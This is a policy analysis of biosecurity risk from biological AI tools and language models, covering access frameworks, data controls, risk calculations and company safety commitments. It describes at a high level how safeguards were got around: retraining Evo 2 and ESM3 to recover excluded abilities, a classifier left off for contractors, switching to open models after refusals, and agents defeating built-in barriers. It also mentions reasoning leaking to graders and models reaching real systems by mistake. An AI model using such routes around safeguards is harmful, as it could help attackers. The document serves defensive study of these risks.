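Most developers of biological AI tools routinely publish their models' weights, while the companies that build leading language models argue about whether to publish theirs. Scientists use biological AI tools to predict a molecule's structure or function, or to design a new molecule. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, the string of letters that represents its building blocks.

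### Why the tools cannot refuse

Chatbot users make requests in words, which often reveal their intent. A biological AI tool usually takes in a sequence or structure and returns a score or another sequence or structure. A vaccine designer and an attacker could submit the same protein and get the same output. Chan and colleagues conclude that refusal training transfers poorly to such tools, because it requires a model that can represent a user's intent and decline a request. Protection has to come from other measures, such as limits on who can use the tool, what data it is trained on and which DNA orders suppliers will fill.

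Limits on users work only if the developer keeps control of the tool, and few developers do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, of which only 3% had any safeguards. Many of the tools come from university laboratories, which normally publish their code and weights and lack the budget to run a controlled service. Steph Guerra of RAND says in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that she worries more about open tools and data, including those from academia, because drug companies already keep much of their data and software private.

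Guerra also says that AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. Researchers have used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. But Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which experiments showed that a new human pathogen designed by AI works. Such a pathogen would probably need several traits at once, and a new sequence is not necessarily dangerous.

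### The Global Risk Index

The most systematic survey of these tools is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in September 2025. The team defined eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and laboratory automation, and found more than 1,100 tools from 76 countries. It then chose 57 of the most advanced and scored each on its potential for misuse and on how mature and available it was (Zakaria 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*).

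| Result | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: needs a case-by-case follow-up | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source. Availability counted towards the score, making open tools more likely to be rated Red, so this figure does not show that dangerous tools are more open than others. The team found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how accessible it was, so developers apparently were not restricting riskier tools more than safer ones.

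The 23% also applies only to the 57 advanced tools, not to all 1,100. The team meant the index to show which tools needed closer testing.

An index of this kind goes out of date quickly. Developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years, and most of the 57 appeared within 18 months of the research. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a planned replacement that would track new tools continuously. It would include a calculator for developers to estimate the risk of their own tools, though RAND says the result would not be a safety certificate.

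### Matching access to risk

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), proposes a way for developers to decide what to do about a tool's risks. The developer rates the tool from 1 to 4, and the rating determines who may use it and in what form.

To rate a tool, the developer first compares it with a list of ways someone could misuse tools of its type. Three features can then raise the rating: new experimental data that other developers don't have, the ability to produce designs unlike anything known, and the ability to work across many kinds of organism. Carter and Butchello would prefer a full assessment with biosecurity experts, but most developers cannot get one.

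| Risk level | Example from the framework | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in experiments | Identified, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of one virus used in gene therapy | Identified users with a reason | Identified, legitimate users |
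| 4, high | Learned from dangerous pathogens' genomes, with new experiments to check its predictions | Identified users with a specific project | Identified users with a reason |

The rules for an API are looser because the developer can monitor its use, and even a simple count of each user's queries can reveal unusual activity. Some developers already restrict a model's weights more tightly than online access to it, for commercial reasons. Google DeepMind, for example, lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3 online but gives the weights only to academic and other non-commercial users.

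The checks on users resemble those that DNA suppliers make on their customers. To qualify as identified and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. If users must also give a reason, they may have to join a video call or show identification, and the developer looks for signs that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications. For a specific project, the developer also checks documents such as a grant and may contact a colleague who knows the plans.

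A university group might train a model to design enzymes that break down plastic, using public data on one enzyme family. The main worry about protein-engineering tools is that someone could use them to make a toxin more harmful, but this model's training data includes no toxins. The group would rate it level 1 and publish everything.

Two years later the group trains a successor on thousands of protein families, and the group's own experiments show that many of the new designs work. The model now has all three features that raise a rating, so the group rates it level 3, although it is still interested only in plastic. Another group might reasonably have chosen level 2, since the model was not trained on pathogen data and the framework has no formula for deciding. At level 3, users must register, whereas anyone could use a level 2 model through the API.

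A doctoral student at a small college registers with her college email address and gets API access. Later she asks for the weights to adapt the model to enzymes from local soil bacteria. She has published nothing yet, so the group talks to her by video, confirms that she has presented at a conference and accepts her explanation. She signs a licence that forbids her to pass the model on. If she breaks the licence, the group can complain but cannot get the copy back.

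### What happened when Evo 2's developers left out viruses

A developer can also try to make a tool safe enough to publish by leaving dangerous material out of its training data, as some language model developers have done. The best-known case is Evo 2, an open model trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals, plants and fungi. The model did poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans, as its developers had intended.

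Other researchers then trained Evo 2 further on some of the kind of data that had been excluded. The retrained model was better at predicting human virus sequences it had not seen, and it beat the original on a test involving variants of the COVID-19 virus. Chan and colleagues describe the recovered ability as modest. Predicting the effects of known variants also falls far short of designing a working virus. The test therefore shows that people can partly undo the exclusion, but it does not show that the retrained model was dangerous.

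Developers of the protein model ESM3 also left out viral data, which noticeably weakened it on virus-related tests. In a later study, testers who supplied part of a known hazardous protein could often get ESM3 to reconstruct the rest. Those testers already knew much of the answer, which makes the result less alarming. Another team altered a genomic model's weights to make retraining less effective, but attackers who understood the method still recovered some of the lost ability.

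Leaving data out of a tool's training set protects against misuse only as long as an attacker lacks that data, and public databases already hold many virus sequences.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in February 2026, proposed that governments control the most dangerous data themselves. The scheme sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are otherwise unrelated. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), gives more detail.

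| Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| BDL-2 | Data on the traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect |
| BDL-3 | Data on the traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread |
| BDL-4 | Data on altered viruses that could cause human pandemics and are more dangerous than known natural strains |

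BDL-0 data would stay unrestricted, and each higher level would add controls to those of the levels below it. Possible controls include security keys, download limits, records of who opened which file, and software that detects unusual behaviour, such as a surge in downloads. Data providers could also plant realistic but useless records that would alert them if an intruder opened one.

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments for the highest levels. An approved scientist sends code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that pass a check can leave. If the scientist trains a model there on very hazardous data, the model's weights also stay inside. England's OpenSAFELY service already gives researchers access to health records in a similar way. Nobody has yet shown that the approach works for training large AI models, which would need far more computing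 power.

The scheme would apply to newly created data. It would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, since rapid sharing can then save lives. That exemption would have to take effect within days to be much use.

### Why control of data may last longer

Restricting a model protects only that model. Carter and Butchello point out that anyone with the code, the training data and enough computing power can build an equivalent, and computing power keeps getting cheaper. Controlling a dataset affects every model that someone might train on it, including models whose designs don't exist yet.

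The most sensitive data is also hard to replace. Records of how changes to a virus affect its behaviour come from laboratory experiments, so an attacker cannot produce them by renting more computers. An attacker who could run those experiments would already have much of the skill the tool was supposed to supply. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that if such data stayed secure, developers could publish models with less worry that someone would retrain them for harm.

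This argument may be wrong to assume that dangerous abilities depend on that kind of experimental data. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will reproduce, and that they would need to revise their scheme if models could learn enough from sequences. A leaked dataset, like a leaked model, also cannot be recalled, so control of data lasts longer only if it starts before the data spreads.

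### AI agents that run the tools

Many biological AI tools have been hard to use, which has provided some protection against misuse. A user has to choose the right tool, install it, prepare the data, fix errors and interpret the output. AI agents can increasingly do this work. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience says he expects people to put biology questions to agents, which will use a suite of specialised tools and explain the results in ordinary language.

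Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, gave agents based on seven leading language models 61 questions about which biological tool to use. Many of the agents scored about 80% when the question named a function, such as designing a protein. All of them did worse when the question described a biological project and left them to work out what was needed.

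The agents also tried to operate two tools that the Global Risk Index had marked as high priority. They had to navigate the software, identify the data it needed and run it. They sometimes succeeded, but most were inconsistent and often failed because they mishandled data. Giving them more biological detail did not reliably help. The exercises were simplified, and Lee and colleagues did not check whether any protein the agents designed would work. The results show that agents can remove some computing obstacles for someone with a general background in biology, but this is much less than designing a weapon.

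Agents also make the risk from one developer's release depend on what other developers release. Suppose a company tests its hosted model in March and finds that it cannot do a certain kind of biological design. In June a university publishes a tool that can. The company's model can now download the tool and run it for a user, so the March result is out of date even though the model has not changed. Similarly, a tool that only a few dozen specialists could operate when its developer published it may become usable by thousands of people once better agents are released.

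The hosted model's safeguards then have to make up for the ones the tool lacks. In Lee and colleagues' tests, closed models often refused risky questions or a filter blocked the exchange, especially when a task involved viral proteins. A user who was refused could switch to an open-weight model. Building safeguards into the tools is not yet a good alternative, since *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that built-in barriers did not stop current agents.

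Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents might also help people approximate a restricted tool from published papers, or restore an ability that a developer had removed from a tool. Either would weaken the NTI framework and the exclusion of training data. The Forum recommends testing models and tools together, and monitoring the software an agent runs and the data it opens throughout a task.

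### Objections and replies

Many academics cannot afford to control access to their tools. Small organisations told Carter and Butchello about the cost of cloud computing and legal advice, and someone also has to check each user for as long as the tool stays online. That is difficult for a laboratory whose software experts leave when they finish their degrees. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for hosting and to support shared platforms that check users. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has already committed to a platform for its own tools. Shared platforms would also be expensive, and the proposal would move much of the cost to funders. That seems reasonable if, as Carter and Butchello expect, fewer tools fall into levels 3 and 4 than into the lower levels.

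Scientists may also damage their careers by withholding a tool. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees, says that it took years to persuade such committees to value open-source software, and that most still would not see a restricted release as a meaningful contribution. Many journals and funders also require open code and data. A platform could partly solve the publication problem by giving reviewers full access to a model that the public cannot download. *Science* has also published a Microsoft-led study of weaknesses in DNA screening, although the study's riskiest data and software are available only through tiered access. Neither approach addresses promotion. The NTI proposals have no strong answer to this objection, and universities would probably have to change what they reward.

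Checks on legitimacy favour people at rich, well-known institutions, as the AI companies' programmes for vetted users do. Some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear losing funding over their research interests. Carter and Butchello reply that an API can widen access, because users need neither powerful computers nor much programming skill, and one expert they interviewed wanted people to make the decisions so that unusual cases are considered fairly. This is a good answer for scientists who only want to run a tool, but it is less help to those who want to take the tool apart or rebuild it and cannot easily prove an affiliation.

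The most basic objection to controls is that the tools are already public. About 47 of the 57 tools in the Global Risk Index had at least one open-source component, and nobody can recall the copies. Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity specialist who writes for NTI, accepts that removing existing data from the internet would probably be futile and could harm public health. She replies that scientists have yet to generate most of the data that future models will need, so controls can still cover it.

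That reply applies only to future tools, so its value depends on how much better they are than today's. Turnover among advanced tools suggests that new controls could start to matter within a few years. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) also predicts that biological tools will continue to need large datasets. But Yassif says it is still unclear whether controlling data on human pathogens would be enough, or whether controls would have to cover much more of biology. Broader controls would be harder to justify to the scientists subject to them, most of whom do no dangerous work.

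## Weighing accidental exposure against deliberate misuse

A developer with limited time and staff has to decide which route to biological harm to close first. A missing filter, a jailbreak and a theft are hard to compare directly, but the developer can estimate how much each adds to the total risk of misuse. Accidents raise that risk by making unfiltered help easier for attackers to get, while intent affects it by determining how many attackers there are.

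### Combining the routes

Suppose N people or groups attempt a biological attack each year. Each route gives every attacker some chance, q, of getting unfiltered help from a developer's model. An attacker succeeds with probability s₁ after getting that help and s₀ otherwise, and a successful attack causes harm C. With three routes, the expected harm that the model adds each year is:

N × [1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × (1 − q₃)] × (s₁ − s₀) × C

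The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one route works, which is 1 minus the chance that all fail. Multiplying the chances of failure is valid only if the routes are independent, meaning that failing on one doesn't change an attacker's chance of succeeding on another.

In an invented example, an attacker has a 5% chance of getting in through a contractor gap, a 10% chance of finding a working jailbreak and a 1% chance of obtaining stolen weights. As in the earlier invented example, there are ten attackers a year, and the model raises each attacker's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 2.5 in 10,000. A successful attack kills 100,000 people.

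| Situation | Attackers who get help | Expected deaths the help adds each year |
|---|---|---|
| All three routes open | 15.4% | 23.0 |
| Contractor gap closed | 10.9% | 16.4 |
| Jailbreaks stopped | 6.0% | 8.9 |
| Theft prevented | 14.5% | 21.8 |
| All three open, plus an equally capable open-weight model | 91.5% | 137.3 |
| The same, with the contractor gap closed | 91.1% | 136.6 |

The expected deaths are averages over many possible years, in nearly all of which no attack succeeds.

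Assuming that the routes are independent affects the estimated total less than the estimated benefit of closing one route. If everyone who could use the contractor gap could also find a jailbreak, closing the gap would stop none of them. The share of attackers who get help would fall by the full 5 percentage points if each attacker could use only one route. The example assumes independence and gives a reduction of 4.5 points, which is probably too high, because a skilled and persistent attacker is likely to do better than average on several routes.

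### How an open model changes the priorities

The last two rows assume that an attacker has a 90% chance of getting the same help from a model that anyone can download. Closing the contractor gap then prevents less than one expected death a year instead of almost seven. The company's filters still work as well as before, but most of the people they stop can use the downloadable model instead.

A developer in that position would do more good by supporting measures that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as screening DNA orders. If the open model is the first of its kind, publishing its weights raises the expected deaths in the example from 23 to 137, far more than any other change in the table.

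The difficulty of each fix also matters. In the example, stopping jailbreaks prevents about twice as many deaths as closing the contractor gap, but it takes years of research and may never fully succeed. A developer can close the contractor gap by correcting a setting to turn the filter back on, which would be worth doing first even if the availability of a good open model meant there was little to gain.

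### Where the calculation misleads

An open model is usually less useful to an attacker than the best closed one. Suppose it raises the chance of success to only 1.5 in 10,000, a third of the gain from the closed model. Closing the contractor gap would then prevent 4.7 expected deaths a year, much closer to the figure with no open model. A security gap therefore matters most when it exposes a model that is much more useful to attackers than the open ones, as the contractor gap probably did with Mythos Preview.

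The formula also uses averages, although attackers differ greatly. Suppose nine of the ten are beginners and one is a trained biologist. The biologist has a 60% chance of getting help, which would raise her chance of success by 10.5 in 10,000. Each beginner has a 10% chance of getting help, which would raise their chance of success by only 0.5 in 10,000. The averages are 15% and 1.5 in 10,000, almost the same as before, and using them in the formula gives 22.5 expected deaths. Calculating expected deaths for each attacker and adding them up gives 67.5, because the attacker most likely to get help would also benefit most from it.

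Developers could avoid this error by stating which attacker they mean. Zhang argues that pre-release assessments routinely leave this out, and proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. Zhang compares this to the analysis plans that medical researchers write before a trial. A developer that did this would probably need a separate calculation for each kind of attacker.

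A yearly calculation understates the risk from routes that the developer cannot reverse. Closing a contractor gap stops new access through it, but a thief can keep stolen weights. At a 1% chance of theft per year, the chance that someone has stolen a copy reaches almost 10% after ten years. The copy may matter less by then if open models have overtaken it, but it could do a lot of harm in the meantime, especially if the thief publishes it and makes it available to every attacker at once.

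Finally, a single value of q doesn't capture how long access lasts, which probably matters more to a novice than to a biologist stuck on one problem. The number of attackers also isn't fixed, since news of an unfiltered model could encourage someone to attempt an attack.

### Why the number of exposed people is a poor guide

The contractor gap gave roughly 50,000 people access, but it could still be less dangerous than a theft by a single group. If only ten of the world's 8 billion people are planning a biological attack, a random group of 50,000 has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of including any of them.

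People choose to apply for contract work, however, so contractors are not a random group. If each of the ten attackers had a 5% chance of getting hired, the chance that at least one of them was among the contractors would be about 40%. The number of contractors is the same in both calculations, but the risk also depends on whether attackers seek access and how easily they can get it.

The second calculation probably overstates the risk from the actual gap. Anthropic did not know that the filters were off, so an attacker had no particular reason to apply. But the company admitted that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, so someone who heard about the gap from a contractor could have used it on purpose.

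A developer assessing a gap should ask how an outsider could learn about it, what they would have to do to get in, and how many people already have access. A service with 50 users and open registration may be more dangerous than one used by 50,000 employees whom the developer has screened.

### How accidents and attacks differ

| | Accidental exposure | Deliberate misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Anthropic has disclosed several safeguard failures in a single year | Biological attacks are very rare, though attempts to get help may be more common |
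| Duration | Until somebody notices | Until the developer fixes the jailbreak or closes the account, or indefinitely if the attacker has the weights |
| Detectability | Nobody is hiding the error, so routine tests can find it if they cover the right service | The attacker may disguise the work as ordinary research |
| Reversibility | The developer can usually restore the safeguard | The developer can close an account but cannot recover stolen weights |
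| Who gets access | Mostly people who have no interest in weapons | People who went looking for help |

It is hard to compare how often accidental exposure and deliberate misuse occur because developers decide what to disclose. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), the source of the five biology cases described earlier, covers deliberate activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Neither these selected cases nor the accidents Anthropic has disclosed can show how often such events occur across the industry.

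A developer may fail to look for accidents, even though they should be easier to find than attacks because nobody is trying to conceal them. US Representative Casar's office (2026) made this point in a letter to Anthropic about the company's cybersecurity tests, in which models had reached real systems by mistake. The first mistake happened in April 2026, but nobody noticed it for about three months. Anthropic started looking two days after OpenAI reported a similar failure, and Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would have caught the problem.

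Developers already look for jailbreaks and suspicious accounts, but deliberate attackers adapt to what developers find. An attacker who meets a new filter may simply try another route, so a fall in one kind of misuse may mean only that attackers have switched to another. Fixes for accidental exposure last longer, because better testing can eliminate a particular accident, and a repaired setting stays repaired unless someone changes it again.

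Some incidents involve both accidental exposure and deliberate misuse. An accidental flaw exposed the API key that contractors obtained, and they then deliberately exploited it, although apparently not for biology. Fixing both the flaw and the weak limits on what the key could do matters more than classifying such a case as one or the other.

### The variants Anthropic considered in February

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic listed eight ways an attacker might get lasting help from its models with a known weapon, but redacted the seventh.

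| Variant | How the attacker gets help | Anthropic's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses a publicly known universal jailbreak | The most likely variant, but such jailbreaks are rare |
| 2 | Finds a private universal jailbreak alone | Plausible, but testing has found few, and most seem to weaken the answers |
| 3 | Gets a private jailbreak from someone else | Unlikely |
| 4 | Obtains or steals a trusted user's exemption | Unlikely, though not implausible |
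| 5 | Steals the weights for private use | Very challenging for most attackers |
| 6 | Uses a copy that someone else stole and spread | Unlikely |
| 7 | Redacted | Redacted |
| 8 | Pieces together help from harmless-looking questions | Unlikely, because of how the classifiers work |

Anthropic's reasons differ in strength. For the second variant, it says that many jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing a known one may also block undiscovered ones. For the third, it notes that a large black-market purchase could expose the buyer to detection. For the sixth, it assumes that a thief would have trouble distributing the model widely without the company noticing and acting to stop it. This last reason is the least convincing of the three, because people quickly copied earlier leaked models.

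The risks from several unlikely routes can add up. If an attacker had a 2% chance of success with each of the seven published variants, and the variants were independent, the combined chance would be about 13%. Anthropic did not publish a probability for each variant, so readers cannot check how it got from the separate judgements to an overall rating.

In all the published variants, an attacker gets past a safeguard or takes something, and none describes an attacker who finds that the safeguard is off. Anthropic did consider this case in a footnote, which says that if its output classifiers failed and the model answered harmful questions, it would treat the period as "somewhat akin to (although worse than)" one in which universal jailbreaks were available. It expected such failures to be rare.

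An outage is worse because the attacker needs no special method and nothing degrades the model's answers. Anthropic's footnote distinguishes such an outage from a failure that produces an error message instead of an answer. A system that returned an error whenever the classifier stopped responding would therefore prevent many outages from becoming dangerous. It would not have helped on the contractor platforms, where a setting, rather than a crash, kept the system from using the classifier.

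Anthropic had expected effective public jailbreaks to be available only occasionally, but the filters were off for contractors every day for eleven months. The filters were on for everyone else, so the total risk depends on how easily an attacker could have become a contractor.

### How the rating changed

This analysis led to the February rating of "very low but not negligible" for known weapons. Anthropic thought the rating applied both to the risk its models added beyond that from other companies' models and to the total risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The second claim is harder to justify, since a company can add little risk simply because its competitors are careless.

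The rating depended on Anthropic knowing everywhere its models were running. Anthropic wrote that it periodically inventoried its deployed models across different services and checked that it could still protect them. But in August, it acknowledged that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", as quoted by The Next Web. It therefore raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low".

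The standard Anthropic was applying may have made the omission easier. Under that standard, the question is whether individuals and small teams would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe through a company's "product surfaces" or by stealing its weights. A platform where contractors rate answers falls into neither category, so someone applying the standard could miss it. A better version would cover anyone who can send the model a question.

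It was right to correct the rating even though Anthropic's search found no clearly concerning misuse. A risk rating concerns what could have happened, given what attackers could do at the time. The lack of known harm is some evidence that few attackers found the gap, but it does not mean that operating without the filter was safe.

Anthropic's assessment of biological risk in August was also "low", according to Mowshowitz. The company had closed the contractor gap by then, so that gap cannot explain the current rating. The more likely reasons are that similar gaps may remain undiscovered and that newer models are more capable.

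The same August report also raised, from "very low" to "low", its rating of the risk that the models themselves would behave harmfully in high-stakes settings. Anthropic attributed that change to its cybersecurity incidents. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but wanted to reflect its uncertainty. The two changes had different causes, and only the contractor gap led the company to correct its February rating for biology.

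The size of each change is unclear. Mowshowitz points out that the labels have no strict definitions, so choosing between them is partly a matter of impression. "Low" might mean twice the risk of "very low" or ten times as much. He also thinks the retrospective correction makes any rating of "very low" harder to defend, since the company may have made other errors.

### What one hidden gap implies about others

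Finding a gap removes one danger, but it is also evidence about how carefully a company checks its systems. Suppose 80 of 100 companies are careful and 20 are careless, and each runs many services. Any given service has a 10% chance of running without its filter at a careful company and a 50% chance at a careless one. Before anyone checks, a service at a randomly chosen company has an 18% chance of a missing filter.

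Now an inspector checks one service at that company and finds the filter missing. This would happen at about eight of the careful companies and ten of the careless ones, so the company is more likely than not to be careless. The chance that the next service also lacks its filter rises from 18% to about 32%. These numbers are invented, but the chance would rise with other numbers too, as long as some companies are more careful than others.

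A developer can allow for this by including undiscovered gaps as another route in the calculation. In the earlier example, closing the contractor gap reduced the share of attackers who got help from about 15% to 11%. A 5% allowance for unknown gaps would bring it back to about 15%. It would be a mistake to assume that a repair has reduced the risk by the full amount unless the developer has also searched for similar errors.

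Anthropic tries to keep a model's written reasoning away from the system that grades the model during training, because a model that learns what the grader wants to see may stop reasoning openly. In August, it said it had discovered more leaks of this reasoning to the grader after believing it had removed almost all of them. It estimated that the grader had seen the reasoning in 5.1% of the relevant training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These leaks do not directly concern biology filters, but they suggest that developers should keep looking for faults after fixing one.

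A company that looks for errors and publishes them will appear less reliable than one that does neither. Mowshowitz says the mistakes Anthropic disclosed were no worse than he would have expected, and that the report moderately improved his overall opinion, provided the company had not left out the worst ones. A second search that covered every service and found nothing would be good reason to lower the allowance for unknown gaps.

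### The case for paying more attention to accidents

Laboratory safety offers a partial parallel. In August 2026, GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, by Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman, argued that discussions of AI and biology had focused too heavily on deliberate misuse. Sudarshan and Hersman want policymakers to pay more attention to accidents, errors and other unintended harm.

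Their first reason is that accidents are a persistent and well-documented problem, both in legitimate research and in secret weapons programmes. They describe laboratory accidents as frequent but usually limited in consequence, and misuse as rarer but often more severe. But an accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979.

AI also allows more people to attempt more ambitious experiments. In a hypothetical case, if laboratories carry out 10,000 risky experiments a year and one in 1,000 goes wrong, there are ten accidents. If AI raises the number of experiments to 15,000 and less experienced staff double the accident rate, there are 30 accidents, even if nobody intends harm.

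Sudarshan and Hersman also expect AI to spread advanced work beyond well-run institutions. They use the term "gray zone" for hobbyists, poorly funded laboratories and newcomers who handle dangerous materials at the edge of the usual safety rules or outside them. Because these people's intentions are harmless or unclear, a filter or investigator looking for malice would probably miss them.

A laboratory accident is only partly comparable to a developer's own error, because the accident can infect someone directly, while a missing filter harms nobody until a person uses the model's answers. A model can also contribute to a laboratory accident when all its safeguards are working, because the scientist's request may be legitimate. Fixing the contractor gap would do little to prevent such accidents.

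GovAI proposes four first steps:

- Developers should require biosafety certification, or a similar assurance, before giving people access to models with high-risk biological abilities.
- A central registry should collect reports of incidents and near misses involving AI in biology.
- Insurers, grant-makers and investors should consider a laboratory's safety standards.
- Automated laboratories should have standards for physical containment and for when an experiment must stop for human review.

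Certification would fit easily into the vetted-access programmes described earlier, some of which already ask about biosafety. But it would favour established institutions, and people in the grey zone may not apply for vetted access. The registry is probably the most useful proposal for AI developers, because near misses happen more often than disasters and could show which safeguards fail. It would work best if developers also reported missing filters, even those nobody exploited.

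### Could rare attacks still matter more?

One reply to GovAI is that frequent small accidents may add up to much less harm than one successful attack. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 laboratory accidents a year cause ten deaths in total, and that an attack killing 10 million people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. The expected death toll from such an attack is 1,000 a year, a hundred times the toll from accidents.

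But that comparison leaves out the worst accidents. If one accident in 10 million started an epidemic that killed 10 million people, accidents would add another 1,000 expected deaths a year and roughly match the attacks. Nobody could measure a rate that low from ordinary accident records. The comparison therefore depends on the small share of accidents that involve organisms capable of spreading widely, and counting minor spills does little to settle it.

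Anthropic's own estimates for novel weapons show how uncertain the risk of deliberate misuse is. Mowshowitz reports that the company's August document put the chance that a given well-resourced group attempts such a weapon at 1% to 10%, and the chance that an attempt produces one at the same range. It put the chance of the weapon then being used or escaping at 5% to 20% per decade. The company's overall estimate ranges from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what these figures give for ten such groups.

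The high end of the range is 400 times the low end. In February, Anthropic cited an International Monetary Fund projection that COVID-19 would cost the world $28 trillion in output from 2020 to 2025. For a catastrophe of that size, expected losses would be between $140 million and $56 billion a year. Anthropic expects a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19, which would raise both figures.

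Mowshowitz considers even the high end too low, though he doesn't offer a full estimate of his own. He argues that the chance of large states attempting such a weapon would be much higher than 10% if they thought it would work, and the company acknowledges credible evidence of secret weapons programmes. He also thinks that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps, and that 5% to 20% per decade is far too low for the chance of use or escape, given the history of laboratory leaks.

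His last point partly supports GovAI. A state that makes a weapon as a deterrent may never intend to release it, so the catastrophe could begin with a leak. Better containment would reduce that risk, although a secret programme is unlikely to submit to outside inspection. GovAI accepts that biosafety cannot replace measures aimed at the most catastrophic attacks, but calls it the foundation of a layered defence.

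The possibility of a rare but enormous attack is a reason for a developer to put irreversible decisions first, such as how to protect the weights of its strongest model and whether to publish them. It is a weaker reason to neglect accidents, because checking that every service has its filters on takes little effort and closes a gap that an attacker could use.

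## Company commitments, laws and outside review

A developer that knows which safeguards matter most may still weaken them later because a rival has released a stronger model or customers dislike the filters. Its own published promise is often the main thing stopping it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to adopt safety frameworks, and four more have joined since. By December 2025, METR had compared twelve published frameworks. Nine included capability thresholds, nine included conditions for holding back a release, and eight included conditions for stopping a model's development.

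### What the frameworks promise

The companies describe the danger in similar terms but compare it with different things.

| Company | A model crosses the biology threshold if it | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | Gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | A world without generative AI |
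| Meta | "Uniquely" enables a catastrophic attack | Other ways to carry out the attack |
| Anthropic (known weapons) | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds | Not stated |

OpenAI uses a fixed baseline, so a model that helps novices counts as dangerous even if many rivals offer the same help. Meta's threshold becomes harder to reach whenever a competitor publishes a capable model, because its baseline moves. This moving baseline also weakens arguments for releasing open weights. xAI's framework relies on numerical test scores but describes them only as measures the company "may utilize".

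OpenAI promises to hold back a model if it cannot reduce the risk enough, and Meta promises to stop developing a model in the same situation. METR lists xAI among the companies that say when they would hold back a release, but not among those that say when they would halt development.

Some of these promises already depended on competitors before 2026. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must publicly acknowledge the change. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

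### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 removed that commitment in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) gives as its reason that the least careful companies would set the pace if others paused. Anthropic admits that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

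Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead, or if all its leading competitors can show that they have contained the risk and Anthropic cannot yet match them. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines by their ability to automate AI research. A model could therefore cross either biology threshold without triggering a promise to delay, though Anthropic says it remains free to pause anyway.

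The argument about competitors is weaker for biology than for AI research. A company can withhold dangerous biology help without stopping work on its models, as Anthropic did when it released Fable 5 and sent nearly all biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do, but it has dropped its promise to stop if those protections turn out to be inadequate.

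### The new threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic has also changed its threshold for considering a model dangerous enough to help with novel weapons. In March 2025 the threshold covered models that could substantially help state programmes with moderate resources. The Next Web reports that a later version covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors. Since 26 May 2026, to meet the threshold, a model has had to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, meaning that a well-funded team could use it for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

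Anthropic's stated reason was "to better track the threat model of concern". The company believes a shortage of experts is the main barrier to novel weapons, so asking whether a model removes that barrier makes some sense. "Significantly help" is also vague enough to cover a model that only reduces the amount a team has to read.

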